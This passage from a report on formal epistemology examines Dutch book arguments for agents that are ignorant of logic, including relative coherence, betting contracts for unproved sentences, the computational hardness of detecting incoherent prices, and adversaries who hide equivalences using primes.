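If all four worlds are possible, any pair of prices between zero and 1 dollar is allowed. For example, the agent can arrive at prices of 60 and 45 cents by putting a weight of 0.45 on both sentences being true, 0.15 on A alone being true and 0.40 on neither being true. With these weights the adversary's average profit is zero, and an adversary who knows no more than the agent is gambling.

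An agent that averages over the possible cases can price A 15 cents above B only if it gives "A is true and B is false" a weight of at least 0.15. Suppose it has checked hundreds of rows without finding a difference, and now prices that sentence at only 1 cent. If it understands how the sentence relates to A and B, it can't price A more than 1 cent above B. Strong evidence of equivalence can therefore shrink a price gap long before there is a proof.

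A proof that A implies B rules out the world where A is true and B is false. After that, the agent exposes itself to a sure loss if it prices A above B. If it prices A at 60 cents and B at 45 cents, an adversary can be certain of making at least 15 cents, even without a proof that B implies A. Proving that B implies A as well rules out the world where only B is true, and the agent must then price the two sentences equally to avoid a sure loss.

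The agent can rule out these worlds without having priced the sentence "A and B are equivalent". If it had a ticket on that sentence, it would start with eight personally possible worlds instead of four, because it would also have to work out what the sentence implies about A and B. Until it did, it could be certain that the sentence was true and still price A and B differently.

*An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona, 2023) extends the framework to agents that learn logical falsehoods. For example, a faulty proof might convince an agent that exactly one of two equivalent sentences, A and B, is true. That would leave only the two middle rows of the table, so the agent's prices for A and B would have to add up to 1 dollar. If it priced A at 60 cents, it would have to price B at 40 cents.

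### Contradictions already on record

Pettigrew says little about when exactly an agent has ruled out a world. For a computer program, Abram Demski suggested a definite test in 2015, called relative coherence. No program can compute coherent prices for every first-order sentence, so any real program has to make do with approximations. Demski's program has a checker that searches a given set of sentences for a contradiction and stops after a fixed time. The program keeps a record of the results, and only the contradictions already found constrain its prices:

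- Every price lies between zero and 1 dollar.
- If the checker has found a contradiction in not-X, the price of X is 1 dollar.
- If the checker has found a contradiction between X and Y, the price of "X or Y" is the sum of their prices.

A search that ends without finding a contradiction puts no constraint on the prices at any one time.

Finding a contradiction between A and not-B, and another between not-A and B, isn't enough to make the program price A and B equally. It could still price A at 60 cents, B at 45, not-A at 40 and not-B at 30, and it would satisfy all three rules if it priced "A or not-B" at 90 and "not-A or B" at 85. The program hasn't yet recorded that B and not-B exclude each other, or that one of them must be true, so its price for not-B doesn't constrain its price for B.

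The following four contradictions are enough:

| Where the checker has found a contradiction | What follows for the prices, in dollars |
|---|---|
| Between A and not-B | P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) |
| In not-(A or not-B) | P(A or not-B) = 1 |
| Between B and not-B | P(B) + P(not-B) = P(B or not-B) |
| In not-(B or not-B) | P(B or not-B) = 1 |

The top two rows make the prices of A and not-B add up to 1 dollar, and the bottom two do the same for B and not-B, so P(A) = P(B). Swapping A and B throughout gives another list that works equally well. The contradictions in the bottom two rows are easy to find, even when B runs to several pages, but the program has to record them before they count. The other three contradictions, without the one in "not-(A or not-B)", prevent the program from pricing A above B, which is enough to rule out prices of 60 and 45 cents.

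Demski asked whether prices that obey the three rules are always safe from an adversary who has only the program's own record, and they are not. Suppose the checker has found that three sentences can't all be true, but has found no contradiction within any one or two of them. The rules don't cover this result because they deal only with contradictions in one sentence or between two, so the program may price each sentence at 80 cents. An adversary who reads the record can sell it all three tickets for $2.40 and will never have to pay back more than $2. Personal Probabilism forbids these prices, since at least one of the sentences is false in every remaining world.

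The condition of equal knowledge is also hard to maintain over time. Demski wanted to show that a program should change its prices by the standard rule for learning from evidence when the checker reports something new. The argument requires an adversary who can find out what the checker will report, and settle bets on it, before the program can. Demski admitted that the only justification for giving the adversary this advantage was that it made the argument work and that a program still seemed able to satisfy the resulting requirement.

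### How ignorant an agent may be

Eells thinks that Hacking's axioms are much too weak. If an agent doesn't know that its prices are incoherent, neither does an adversary who knows no more than the agent. Eells says that Hacking's theory therefore "requires only that you not know that you're not coherent", which makes its requirements easier to meet for an agent that thinks less. An agent that never compared the two short sentences about the mill and the port could price them at 60 and 45 cents and still count as rational.

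Eells also objects to drawing the line between kinds of logic. The philosopher Daniel Garber had proposed requiring agents to recognise every truth-table tautology but not the truths of richer logics. That rule would require an agent to give equal prices to the long sentences about fifty businesses, because a truth table can show they are equivalent, but would let it give different prices to "not every ship in the harbour has insurance" and "some ship in the harbour has no insurance", which almost anyone can see are equivalent. Eells suggests that the line should instead depend on how complex the logical facts are, or that rationality might come in degrees, depending on how much complexity an agent can handle. He does not provide a measure of complexity.

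Eells's summary does not quite fit Pettigrew's version. An agent might follow a proof that A and B are equivalent but forget to update its prices. It does not know that it is incoherent, but it has ruled out the worlds where A and B differ, so it violates Personal Probabilism. The objection is stronger when the agent never looked for a proof. Pettigrew accepts that such an agent's prices may be coherent, and would criticise it only for skipping reasoning that was worth the effort. On this view, the agent that misprices the mill and port tickets is negligent, but the Dutch book alone doesn't show that.

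Dogramaci raises a more drastic objection, that norms of this kind may forbid nothing. He targets a related theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, which requires a person's degrees of belief to fit whatever might be true as far as that person is concerned. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of one half, snow one half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. These probabilities look mistaken if the person thinks that rain and snow exclude each other, but we could always say instead that, for this person, it might both rain and snow. Similarly, whenever an agent prices A above B, we could say that for this agent A might be true and B false. Dogramaci thinks it is never correct to call someone irrational when such an innocent interpretation is available, so nobody would ever break the norm.

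Pettigrew replies that even if there is no sentence that everyone has to be certain of, it doesn't follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. After years of teaching logic, Pettigrew has proved many times that "if *p* then *q*" implies "if not-*q* then not-*p*", and has therefore ruled out every world in which it fails. Ruling out worlds and setting degrees of belief are separate processes, so a lapse could still leave Pettigrew only 50 per cent confident of this law, which would break the norm.

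This reply succeeds only if there is evidence, apart from an agent's prices, of what the agent has ruled out. That evidence might be a worked proof in a person's notebook or, for Demski's program, the record of contradictions, which stays the same however charitably anyone interprets the prices. Dogramaci's worry is harder to dismiss for an agent with no such record.

Dogramaci's solution changes Hacking's "knows" to "is in a position to know", because otherwise people could escape a requirement by refusing to believe something. If an agent has considered two sentences, or ought to have, and is in a position to know that the first is not true without the second, it should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. If it is also in a position to know the converse, it must give both sentences the same price. We are in a position to know what follows from our knowledge by simple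 steps, but not a remote result like Fermat's Last Theorem unless we have a proof. The agent should therefore give the short mill and port sentences the same price, but may price the long pair differently.

But a proof that the long pair is equivalent can also consist of simple steps. If agents had to take every simple step, they would have to be logically omniscient, that is, know every logical truth. Dogramaci avoids this with an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who held that people shouldn't clutter their minds with conclusions they have no interest in. An agent doesn't have to work out the sentences in the middle of a long proof if it has no reason to care about them. This protects a trader less, because someone with thousands of dollars in tickets on A and B probably ought to care about anything that connects them. How much of the proof they have to work out will then depend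 on how much money is at stake.

David Christensen, who defends logical omniscience as an ideal, compares it to perfect chess. Even Garry Kasparov falls short of perfect play, but that does not make him a bad player. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make a move, while a believer need not form an opinion. That answer is less help to an agent that must post a price for every ticket, because it cannot abstain. Pettigrew accepts that logical omniscience is a requirement for ideal agents with unlimited computing power and storage. The original argument may then be right about such agents without showing that any real trader is irrational.

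### Losses that depend only on logical form

Mahtani's test for a sure loss does not depend on what the agent knows. It lets the meanings of ordinary words vary while logical words such as "and", "not" and "all" keep theirs. A set of bets counts against an agent only if it loses money under every such interpretation. This is like facing an adversary who sees the agent's sentences and prices, and understands the logical words and the structure of each sentence, but doesn't know what the other words mean.

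In one of Mahtani's examples, Alan values a ticket that pays £1 if all whales are mammals at 60 pence, and a ticket that pays £1 if not all whales are mammals at 50 pence. An adversary can sell him both for £1.10 and will have to pay back exactly £1 whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean, so Alan is incoherent. In another example, Charlotte is 75 per cent confident that London is a capital city, but only 80 per cent confident that this is her degree of belief. An adversary who can see her degrees of belief can pay her 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if she is 75 per cent confident, and is sure to make 20 pence. Mahtani does not count this as a Dutch book, because Charlotte would win if the word "credence" (degree of belief) meant something else. It seems right that a coherent person can be unsure of their exact degrees of belief.

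The sentences about fifty businesses are equivalent because of their logical form, so an agent that doesn't know this still loses 15 cents under every interpretation. The agent is therefore incoherent, however long it would take to check the equivalence. Eells's complaint that Garber ignores complexity also applies to the line Mahtani draws.

An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic can be made to lose money under every interpretation, even when it misprices an equivalence that holds only under some. "The warehouse holds 391 crates" and "the warehouse holds 17 times 23 crates" can differ in truth value if "times" means "plus". Suppose the agent prices these sentences at 60 and 45 cents, and prices the conjunction of the axioms used to prove them equivalent at 1 dollar. The adversary sells the agent a ticket on the first sentence, buys one on the second, and sells it a ticket on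 the axioms. Under any interpretation where the axioms are true, the two crate sentences agree and the adversary gains 15 cents. Under any other interpretation, the agent loses its dollar on the axioms, which covers the most the adversary could lose on the crate tickets. The adversary therefore makes at least 15 cents under every interpretation. The same reasoning applies to Savage's remote digit of pi, so an agent that is sure of the axioms but hasn't calculated the digit can also face a sure loss.

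Mahtani also notes that her test is too strict in one awkward case. "There are at least two things" contains only logical vocabulary, so no reinterpretation of its words can make it false. An adversary allowed to know facts about the world can therefore always win money from someone who is unsure of the sentence. Yet a person who is unsure how many things exist could be badly deluded without being incoherent.

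Mahtani's later *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* is more pessimistic, concluding that Dutch book theorems can't justify any principle of rationality. A "guaranteed" loss might mean a loss in every metaphysically possible world, in every world compatible with what the agent knows, or under every interpretation of the agent's words. Which agents count as irrational depends on the reading. If we choose a reading because it fits our existing views about who is irrational, we beg the question against anyone who disagrees.

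Pettigrew chooses personally possible worlds because he thinks rationality is a matter of doing well from a limited perspective. But the argument for that view relies on judgements about particular people, such as the person who has never heard that Carmichael and Ture were the same man, and a defender of logical omniscience could reject those judgements. Once the parties agree on which worlds are open, they can use de Finetti's theorem to identify exactly which prices are unsafe, but they can't use it to decide whether a world that a long calculation would rule out should count as open.

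Demski has also suggested giving up the search for a sharp line between a Dutch book and a loss to someone better informed, at least for embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about and have limited computing power. Suppose an agent has measured two sides of a right triangle and accepts a bet on the length of the third. An adversary who has calculated the length wins. We could call this a Dutch book, since the answer follows from what the agent has measured, or we could say the adversary had inside information. If there is no principled way to choose between these descriptions, an agent can learn to avoid logical mistakes the same way it learns to avoid mistakes about horse races. When it keeps losing to the same adversary, it can infer that the adversary knows something it doesn't and stop accepting the bets. It can't guarantee that it will never accept a Dutch book, but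 it may be able to limit how much it loses before it learns.

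## When a bet on an unproved sentence pays out

The tickets on the mill and the port pay by a known date, when everyone can see which businesses have closed. A ticket on a mathematical sentence pays only when someone finds a proof or a disproof. Bettors on Fermat's Last Theorem would have waited more than 350 years. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so a ticket that needs a proof from those axioms would never pay.

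De Finetti kept such cases out of the theory. *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, by Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, points out that he counted something as an event only if the bettors had fixed in advance what would verify or disprove it. Hacking, who wanted to apply betting to logic and mathematics, instead changed the contract so that no money moves until the truth value is settled. Someone who buys a bet on a sentence at 60 cents pays nothing at first. If the sentence turns out true, the buyer pays the 60 cents and collects a dollar, for a gain of 40 cents. If it turns out false, the buyer just pays the 60 cents.

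### One price gap under two contracts

Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed a conjecture about prime numbers by letter in 1742. Here are two modern versions of it:

- A: "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes."
- B: "Every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes."

It is easy to prove that A and B are equivalent, however hard it is to prove either one. If A is true, subtracting 2 from any even number above 5, or 3 from any odd one, leaves an even number above 2, which is the sum of two primes. The number subtracted is the third prime. If B is true, adding 2 to any even number above 2 gives an even number that is the sum of three primes. One of them must be 2, since three odd numbers never add up to an even one, so the original number is the sum of the other two.

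Suppose an agent has missed this and prices A at 60 cents and B at 45 before anyone has settled either. The adversary sells A to the agent and buys B from it. The adversary then owes the agent a dollar if A is true, and the agent owes the adversary a dollar if B is true.

| What happens | Adversary's balance if tickets are paid for in advance | Adversary's balance under Hacking's contract |
|---|---|---|
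| Both settle together | +15 cents | +15 cents |
| A settles first, as true | −85 cents until B settles, then +15 | −40 cents until B settles, then +15 |
| A settles first, as false | +15 cents throughout | +60 cents until B settles, then +15 |
| B settles first, as true | +115 cents until A settles, then +15 | +55 cents until A settles, then +15 |
| B settles first, as false | +15 cents throughout | −45 cents until A settles, then +15 |
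| Neither ever settles | +15 cents | 0 |
| Someone proves the equivalence, but neither sentence ever settles | +15 cents | 0 |

The negative balances are temporary debts, and the adversary needs a reserve to cover them. If tickets are paid for in advance, it must add 85 cents of its own to the 15 cents it has already collected. Under Hacking's contract, 45 cents covers the worst case. To make a profit of $1,500 on ten thousand pairs, the adversary would need a reserve of $8,500 with advance payment or $4,500 under Hacking's contract.

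An adversary that has a proof of the equivalence can avoid the debt if the referee accepts that proof. Once someone proves A, the adversary can add its short equivalence proof and present the result as a proof of B. An adversary that only suspects the equivalence can't do this, so if A settles as true and B never settles, it permanently loses 85 cents on tickets paid for in advance, or 40 cents under Hacking's contract.

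If neither sentence ever settles, an agent that paid in advance loses 15 cents, but one under Hacking's contract loses nothing. The second agent therefore never faced a sure loss, even if A and B were bound to settle together. Its position is still bad, because it can lose 15 cents and can't gain anything. But calling that position irrational requires a stricter rule than the one against sure losses, such as a rule against bets that might lose and can't win.

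The axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are a real example of the last row of the table. They are equivalent, but the other usual axioms of set theory don't settle either one. An adversary holding prepaid tickets on such a pair could propose cancelling them against each other, which would free its reserve. Under Hacking's contract, the proof of equivalence removes the risk that one sentence will settle without the other, but the 15 cents is still due only at settlement.

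Delay also reduces the profit under Hacking's contract. At 5 per cent interest, 15 cents paid in fifty years is worth about 1.3 cents today. In Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003), a winning ticket pays a dollar plus the market interest earned since the day of the bet. The interest compensates for late payment, but not for tickets that never pay. Logical induction, which a later section covers, avoids the wait by valuing unsettled tickets in every way consistent with the proofs so far.

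### Prices when a bet may never settle

A prepaid ticket on a sentence is worthless to an agent who knows that the sentence will never be settled. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the only safe price for such a ticket is zero. Their example is an electron whose position or energy an observer can measure, but not both. "The electron has this position" and "the electron has this energy" can each have an ordinary price. No one will ever verify "it has this position and this energy", so a ticket on that sentence must cost nothing. The same holds for the other three combinations of true and false, whereas ordinary probability would make the four prices add up to a dollar.

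Mathematicians rarely know in advance that a sentence will never be proved or disproved, and no program can determine this for every sentence of arithmetic. Demski, who proposed relative coherence as a test for programs, examined the addition rule when bettors are unsure whether a sentence will be settled. Suppose an agent will trade a ticket on "A or not-A" at a dollar, and prices A at 70 cents and not-A at 60. An adversary sells it the A and not-A tickets for $1.30 and buys the "A or not-A" ticket for a dollar. That ticket pays a dollar at once because the sentence is a tautology, and the adversary will never owe more than a dollar on the other two, so it makes at least 30 cents.

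Suppose instead that the agent prices A at 30 cents and not-A at 20. The adversary would have to reverse its trades, selling the combined ticket and buying the separate ones. It would owe a dollar immediately, and the tickets it bought might never pay. The argument therefore shows only that when two sentences exclude each other, their prices can't add up to more than the price of "one or the other". They can still add up to less. This weaker rule is called sub-additivity.

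Sub-additivity lets an agent give equivalent sentences different prices. The ordinary axioms prevent this by requiring the prices of A and B each to add up to a dollar with the price of not-B. Sub-additivity only requires each sum to be a dollar or less, so the agent can price A at 60 cents, B at 45 and not-B at 30. To be sure of profiting from the gap between A and B, an adversary needs a guarantee that B will pay if A does, which depends on how the referee decides which tickets to pay.

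The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray studied bets settled by a referee who never misses an entailment. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2015) describe his game in *Coherence in the aggregate*. The players eventually learn some fact, which may not decide every sentence they have bet on. A ticket pays a dollar if its sentence follows from that fact by classical logic. Jaffray proved that prices are safe from a sure loss if and only if they form a belief function. To build one, the agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the facts it might learn, and prices each sentence at the combined weight of the facts that entail it. For example, an agent that puts 0.3 on learning A, 0.2 on learning not-A and 0.5 on learning nothing relevant would price A at 30 cents, not-A at 20 cents and "A or not-A" at a dollar. Equivalent sentences must have equal prices because any fact that entails one also entails the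 other, and the referee recognizes both entailments.

Weatherson's version starts from Harman's remark that bettors care whether anyone will discover the truth, as well as what it is. In one of Weatherson's examples, the bet is on whether a suspect committed a murder. Someone who doubts that the truth will ever be discovered might pay less than 50 cents for "yes" and less than 50 for "no". Sub-additivity allows this while keeping "yes or no" at a dollar. Weatherson instead lets that price fall, by having a ticket on "p or q" pay only when the ticket on p or the ticket on q pays. If "yes" costs 30 cents and "no" costs 20, "yes or no" costs 50.

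The matching logic is intuitionistic logic, in which proving "p or q" requires proving one of the two, and "p or not-p" is not a general law. Weatherson's rules for prices are:

- An intuitionistic contradiction costs nothing.
- A theorem of intuitionistic logic costs 1 dollar.
- If p entails q in intuitionistic logic, p costs no more than q.
- The prices of p and q add up to the prices of "p or q" and "p and q".

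An agent will value some bundle of tickets above another that always pays at least as much if and only if it breaks one of these rules. The proof assumes that the agent values a bundle at the sum of its tickets' prices, which Weatherson admits is unrealistic.

The third rule forces equal prices for sentences that are equivalent in intuitionistic logic, but no longer does so for some sentences that are equivalent in classical logic. "The mill stays open or the port stays open" entails "the mill and the port will not both close", but the converse fails in intuitionistic logic. Suppose the council guarantees that at least one will stay open, and nobody ever learns which. The "not both" ticket pays and the "or" ticket doesn't, so an adversary who sold the first at 60 cents and bought the second at 45 loses 85 cents. The prices from the start of the report are therefore allowed, although the reverse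 prices, 45 cents for "not both" and 60 for "or", are not. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must still give the two versions of Goldbach's conjecture the same price, because the proof that links them also works in intuitionistic logic.

Pricing equivalent sentences equally also guarantees less in intuitionistic logic than in classical logic. In classical probability, equal prices and the addition rule together ensure that no sentence costs more than one it entails. Weatherson constructs prices that are equal for all intuitionistically equivalent sentences and satisfy the other rules, but set p at 60 cents and "not not-p" at 50. A ticket on "not not-p" pays whenever a ticket on p does, so an adversary who sells the agent the p ticket and buys the other makes at least 10 cents.

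Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, finds that the price of a bet also depends on the contract in a logic for sentences that may lack a truth value. If the parties call off the bet when its sentence has no truth value, the price is the probability that the sentence is true given that it has one. If the bet stands but pays nothing in that case, the price is the probability that the sentence is true.

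The contracts for Goldbach's conjecture differ in much the same way. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident of A. It expects someone to find a counterexample if A is false, but sees only a one-in-three chance of a proof if A is true. It then gives a 30 per cent chance to a proof, 10 per cent to a disproof and 60 per cent to neither. It values a prepaid ticket at 30 cents. Under Hacking's contract the fair price is 75 cents, because a proof accounts for three-quarters of the chance of settlement. Both prices are below the 90 cents that would match the agent's confidence in A.

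### Gaifman's local algebras and the payoff objection

Jaffray and Weatherson both assume a referee who sees every entailment in the chosen logic. The philosopher Haim Gaifman limits the logic itself in "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004). He assigns probabilities within a local algebra built from a finite stock of sentences, and he counts only proofs made up entirely of those sentences. If the stock contains A and B but not the steps that prove them equivalent, the agent can price A at 60 cents and B at 45 and still obey the rules of probability within the algebra. Adding the missing steps makes A and B equivalent there, so their prices must then agree.

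Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane challenged this approach in "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?" (2012). If Gaifman's probabilities are betting prices, something must determine when each bet pays. If the truth conditions of the sentences determine this, tickets on A and B pay the same in every circumstance, so the price gap produces a sure loss and the agent again needs logical omniscience to avoid it. If something else determines the payoffs, it is unclear what the agent is buying for 60 cents.

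The best reply is to accept that a sentence's truth determines what a bet on it pays, but deny that agents must therefore be logically omniscient. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) keeps the standard payoffs and changes only the set of worlds in which an agent must lose for the loss to count as sure. These are the agent's personally possible worlds, the ones it has not yet ruled out by reasoning. Tickets on A and B in fact pay the same, but an agent that has not found the proof that A and B are equivalent still has personally possible worlds in which the tickets pay differently.

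No possible world makes A true and B false, so it may be unclear what it means for a ticket to pay in such a world. Pettigrew takes no position on what impossible worlds are and requires only that each one make every sentence the agent has priced either true or false. The agent can also understand the bets without a theory of impossible worlds. It knows what a proof of A would be and what a counterexample to B would be (a whole number above 5 that is not the sum of three primes), but it doesn't know that the two can't both exist.

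This reply explains what the agent is betting on, but not who pays if no proof ever appears. The parties could name a proof-checking program as referee and set a deadline. "The checker accepts a proof of A by 2040" is an ordinary event that may happen without the matching event for B, so pricing the two differently need not be a mistake. The payoff is then clear, but the price measures the agent's confidence that a proof will arrive in time, so an agent that is 90 per cent confident of A could reasonably pay 30 cents or less.

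## How hard it is to find an equivalence, and how easy to hide one

A program can check a proof that two sentences are equivalent, but someone has to find the proof first. For sentences that a truth table can settle, deciding equivalence is coNP-complete, which means that polynomial-time programs can translate every other problem in coNP into it.

A sentence is a tautology exactly when it is equivalent to "the mill closes or the mill does not close", so any test for equivalence is also a test for tautologies. Such a test also solves the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether a sentence is true in at least one row of its truth table, because a sentence is false in every row exactly when its negation is a tautology. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a polynomial-time test for equivalence would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

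Few computer scientists expect that. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The result implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials, but it leaves P versus NP open.

These results concern how fast the work grows, so they do not show that any particular pair of sentences is hard to check. *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality* (Lingamneni 2013) cites a method that solves SAT problems in a standard form, with three basic sentences or negations per clause, in roughly (4/3)ⁿ steps for *n* basic sentences. For fifty basic sentences that is under two million steps, although the truth table has more than a quadrillion rows. For five hundred, the number of steps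 has 63 digits. An agent may therefore have less excuse for missing an equivalence about fifty businesses than the size of the table suggests.

First-order logic has no such formula. For any computer program, one can write a first-order sentence that is a logical truth exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop, so there is no general test for first-order equivalence.

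### Checking a whole list of prices

An adversary will often start with a list of prices and no particular pair of sentences in mind. It needs to know whether the whole list is coherent, a problem known as probabilistic satisfiability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, take an example from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, in which A has probability 0.8, B has 0.3 and "if A then B" has 0.6.

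If these are an agent's prices in dollars, an adversary can sell it tickets on A and on "if A then B" for $1.40 and buy a ticket on B for 30 cents, which puts the adversary $1.10 ahead. At settlement the adversary pays a net $1 in three of the four possible cases and nothing if A is false and B is true, so the agent loses at least 10 cents.

In general, the adversary has to look for weights on the rows of the truth table that produce every price, as in de Finetti's theorem. Each row has its own unknown weight, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues point out that if any set of weights fits *m* prices, some set with at most *m* + 1 weights above zero also fits. Proving that 20 prices are coherent therefore requires listing at most 21 rows and their weights, which puts the problem in NP.

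The problem is also NP-complete, even if no sentence on the list has more than two parts. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this with a puzzle about colouring a network, which can be restated as a puzzle about storing cargo at the port. Suppose there are three sheds, and certain pairs of cargoes must not share one. The agent doesn't know where any cargo is, so it prices "cargo 7 is in the north shed" and every similar sentence at a third of a dollar. The agent is certain that no cargo is in two sheds and that no forbidden pair shares a shed, so it prices each sentence that says so at a dollar.

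These prices are coherent exactly when some safe arrangement of the cargoes exists. If one exists, the agent can rotate the sheds to get three safe arrangements, and a weight of one third on each produces its prices. If none exists, no weights can produce them. Deciding whether a safe arrangement exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

All of this concerns checking prices that someone has already posted. An agent that sets its own prices can make them coherent with fairly little computation. Suppose it writes down 10,000 scenarios for the town, each specifying which businesses close, and prices every sentence at the fraction of scenarios in which it is true. Two sentences with the same truth table are true in the same scenarios, so the agent gives them the same price even if it never notices they are equivalent. It could not price the two long sentences at 60 and 45 cents.

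The method gives a price of zero to any event that happens in none of the scenarios, even if the event could happen. If the agent learns a complicated fact, such as the full list of forbidden cargo pairs, finding even one scenario that fits it may be NP-hard. The method also can't price an unknown digit of pi, because the agent would have to calculate the digit to write a correct scenario.

### A sure win made of simple tickets

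Lingamneni gives a short proof that a sure win can be hard to recognise even when every ticket is simple. In a small version, a seller offers four tickets, on "both the mill and the port stay open", "only the mill stays open", "only the port stays open" and "neither stays open". Each costs $1 and pays $5 if its sentence is true. Exactly one of them pays, so a buyer who takes all four for $4 always gains $1. If the seller leaves out the last ticket, a buyer of the other three loses all $3 if both businesses close.

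The full version has *n* tickets, each on a conjunction of three basic sentences or their negations, such as "the mill stays open, the bank closes and the port stays open". Each ticket costs $1 and pays *n* + 1 dollars if its conjunction is true.

- If at least one of the conjunctions is true in every row, someone who buys all the tickets pays *n* dollars and receives at least *n* + 1. The gain is at least $1.
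- If all the conjunctions are false in some row, no ticket pays in that row, so any purchase can lose.

The tickets therefore offer a sure win exactly when joining all *n* conjunctions with "or" gives a tautology. Checking whether a sentence of this form is a tautology is as hard as SAT, so spotting a sure win is too. With 200 businesses and 1,000 tickets, the truth table has 2²⁰⁰ rows, and the only losing row could be any of them.

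A buyer willing to take a risk can skip this computation, which is needed only to show that the seller's loss is certain. If the businesses are equally likely to close or stay open, independently of one another, each three-part ticket has a one-in-eight chance of paying. With 1,000 tickets on offer, a $1 ticket is worth about $125 on average. Anyone who can work that out will buy, and the seller will probably be ruined.

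An adversary finds a Dutch book by choosing which tickets to trade and in what amounts, then checks it by confirming that those trades make money in every row. In Lingamneni's construction, the only purchase worth testing is "buy everything", so the adversary only has to do the check.

An adversary that has found a Dutch book may also have to convince a referee who hasn't done the same work. If the supposed Dutch book is not one, a single row of the truth table is enough to show it. If it is one, the adversary may have no short proof, so it is easier to document that prices are coherent than that they are not. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a way for a referee with an ordinary computer to test such a claim without a short proof, by asking the adversary randomly chosen questions. The adversary needs enormous computing power to answer them, but it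 has almost no chance of passing if its claim is false.

### Lingamneni's dilemma

Lingamneni uses the ticket construction to argue that no formal rule can define rationality, starting from a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet costs $10 and pays $25 if some event happens, and another costs $10 and pays $25 if it doesn't. Together they make a sure profit of $5. Neither bet looks safe by itself to an agent who can only place the event's probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but turning down both seems foolish. Julian Jonker discusses a rule that compares whole packages of bets and selects the one whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. An agent following this rule buys both bets.

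For longer lists of bets, that rule requires the agent to spot every sure win. Lingamneni concludes that any general rule that runs in polynomial time will miss some sure wins, as the agent did by turning down both of Elga's bets. A rule that catches all of them will sometimes take exponential time, so no real agent can follow it. Such a rule also gives the agent little guidance, because it amounts to searching everything and picking the best.

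The argument depends on a widely believed conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and on the claim that it can be rational to have vague probabilities or to refuse any risk of loss. Elga denies that vague probabilities are rational. An agent with exact probabilities can judge each bet separately, and will buy at least one of the two.

Lingamneni argues that hard cases matter even if they are rare. Modern SAT programs do well on typical problems, but a decision rule is supposed to protect the agent from adversaries, and an adversary can choose exactly the problems on which the agent's program fails. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that agents should at least try to get closer to ideal rationality, using training and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni doubts that this is possible in general, because an agent can write down in minutes a problem that no device may be able to solve before the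 heat death of the universe.

Lingamneni treats "rational" as a vague word like "heap". On this view, it is irrational to miss Elga's pair of bets but not a Dutch book over hundreds of sentences, and there is no exact point where the obligation to notice stops. This seems right about exploiting other people's mistakes, but it has less bearing on avoiding one's own, because an agent that prices sentences from a fixed list of scenarios is safe from truth-table Dutch books even if it can't recognise one.

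### An adversary that builds the equivalence

An adversary can make an equivalence instead of searching for one. Suppose the agent prices A, "the mill stays open", at 60 cents. The adversary picks two large secret primes, the smaller of which ends in 3, and publishes only their product, N. It then asks the agent to price B, "the mill stays open and the smaller prime factor of N ends in 3."

A and B are equivalent given the axioms of arithmetic. The adversary knows this because it chose the primes, but the agent would have to factor N to find out. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and the agent can't tell from the last digit of N how its smaller factor ends. The agent might therefore give the digit a one-in-four chance of being 3 and price B at 15 cents. The adversary sells the agent A for 60 cents and buys B from it for 15, for a sure profit of 45 cents. When the tickets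 settle, the adversary publishes the two primes, and anyone can multiply them to check.

RSA-896 is one such number, with 270 digits. Stephen Weis factored it on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and both factors end in 9 (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). The day before, 25 cents would have been a reasonable price for a ticket on "the smaller prime factor of RSA-896 ends in 9", and that ticket is now worth a dollar. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), the factoring took ten days and about as much computation as one graphics processor would do in 30 years. An ordinary computer can make a new number of the same kind and size in less than a second.

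The adversary wins because it knows how the sentence was made, even if its computer is identical to the agent's. The agent could set the same trap with primes of its own. Hacking's condition that the adversary must know no more than the agent rules out this trap, but limiting the adversary to the agent's computing power does not.

The trap requires more than P ≠ NP, which would only guarantee that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case. The adversary also needs a way to generate hard problems on demand, together with their answers. Factoring seems to provide this, but no one has proved that it is hard. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that a large quantum computer could factor N in polynomial time using Shor's algorithm, though no one has built one.

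Ordinary computers are also getting better at factoring. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that AI agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit numbers, but that numbers of 2048 bits or more remained secure. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which schemes were affected, but they said that the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers did not share the weaknesses. An adversary should therefore be wary of relying on factoring, and could switch to another calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse.

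### Disguising a whole sentence

The prime trap hides a single digit, but an adversary could use program obfuscation to disguise an entire sentence. A circuit, which is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, can represent a sentence about 200 businesses. Its input is a list of which businesses close, and its output is true or false. An obfuscator turns one circuit into another that gives the same output for every input but hides how it works.

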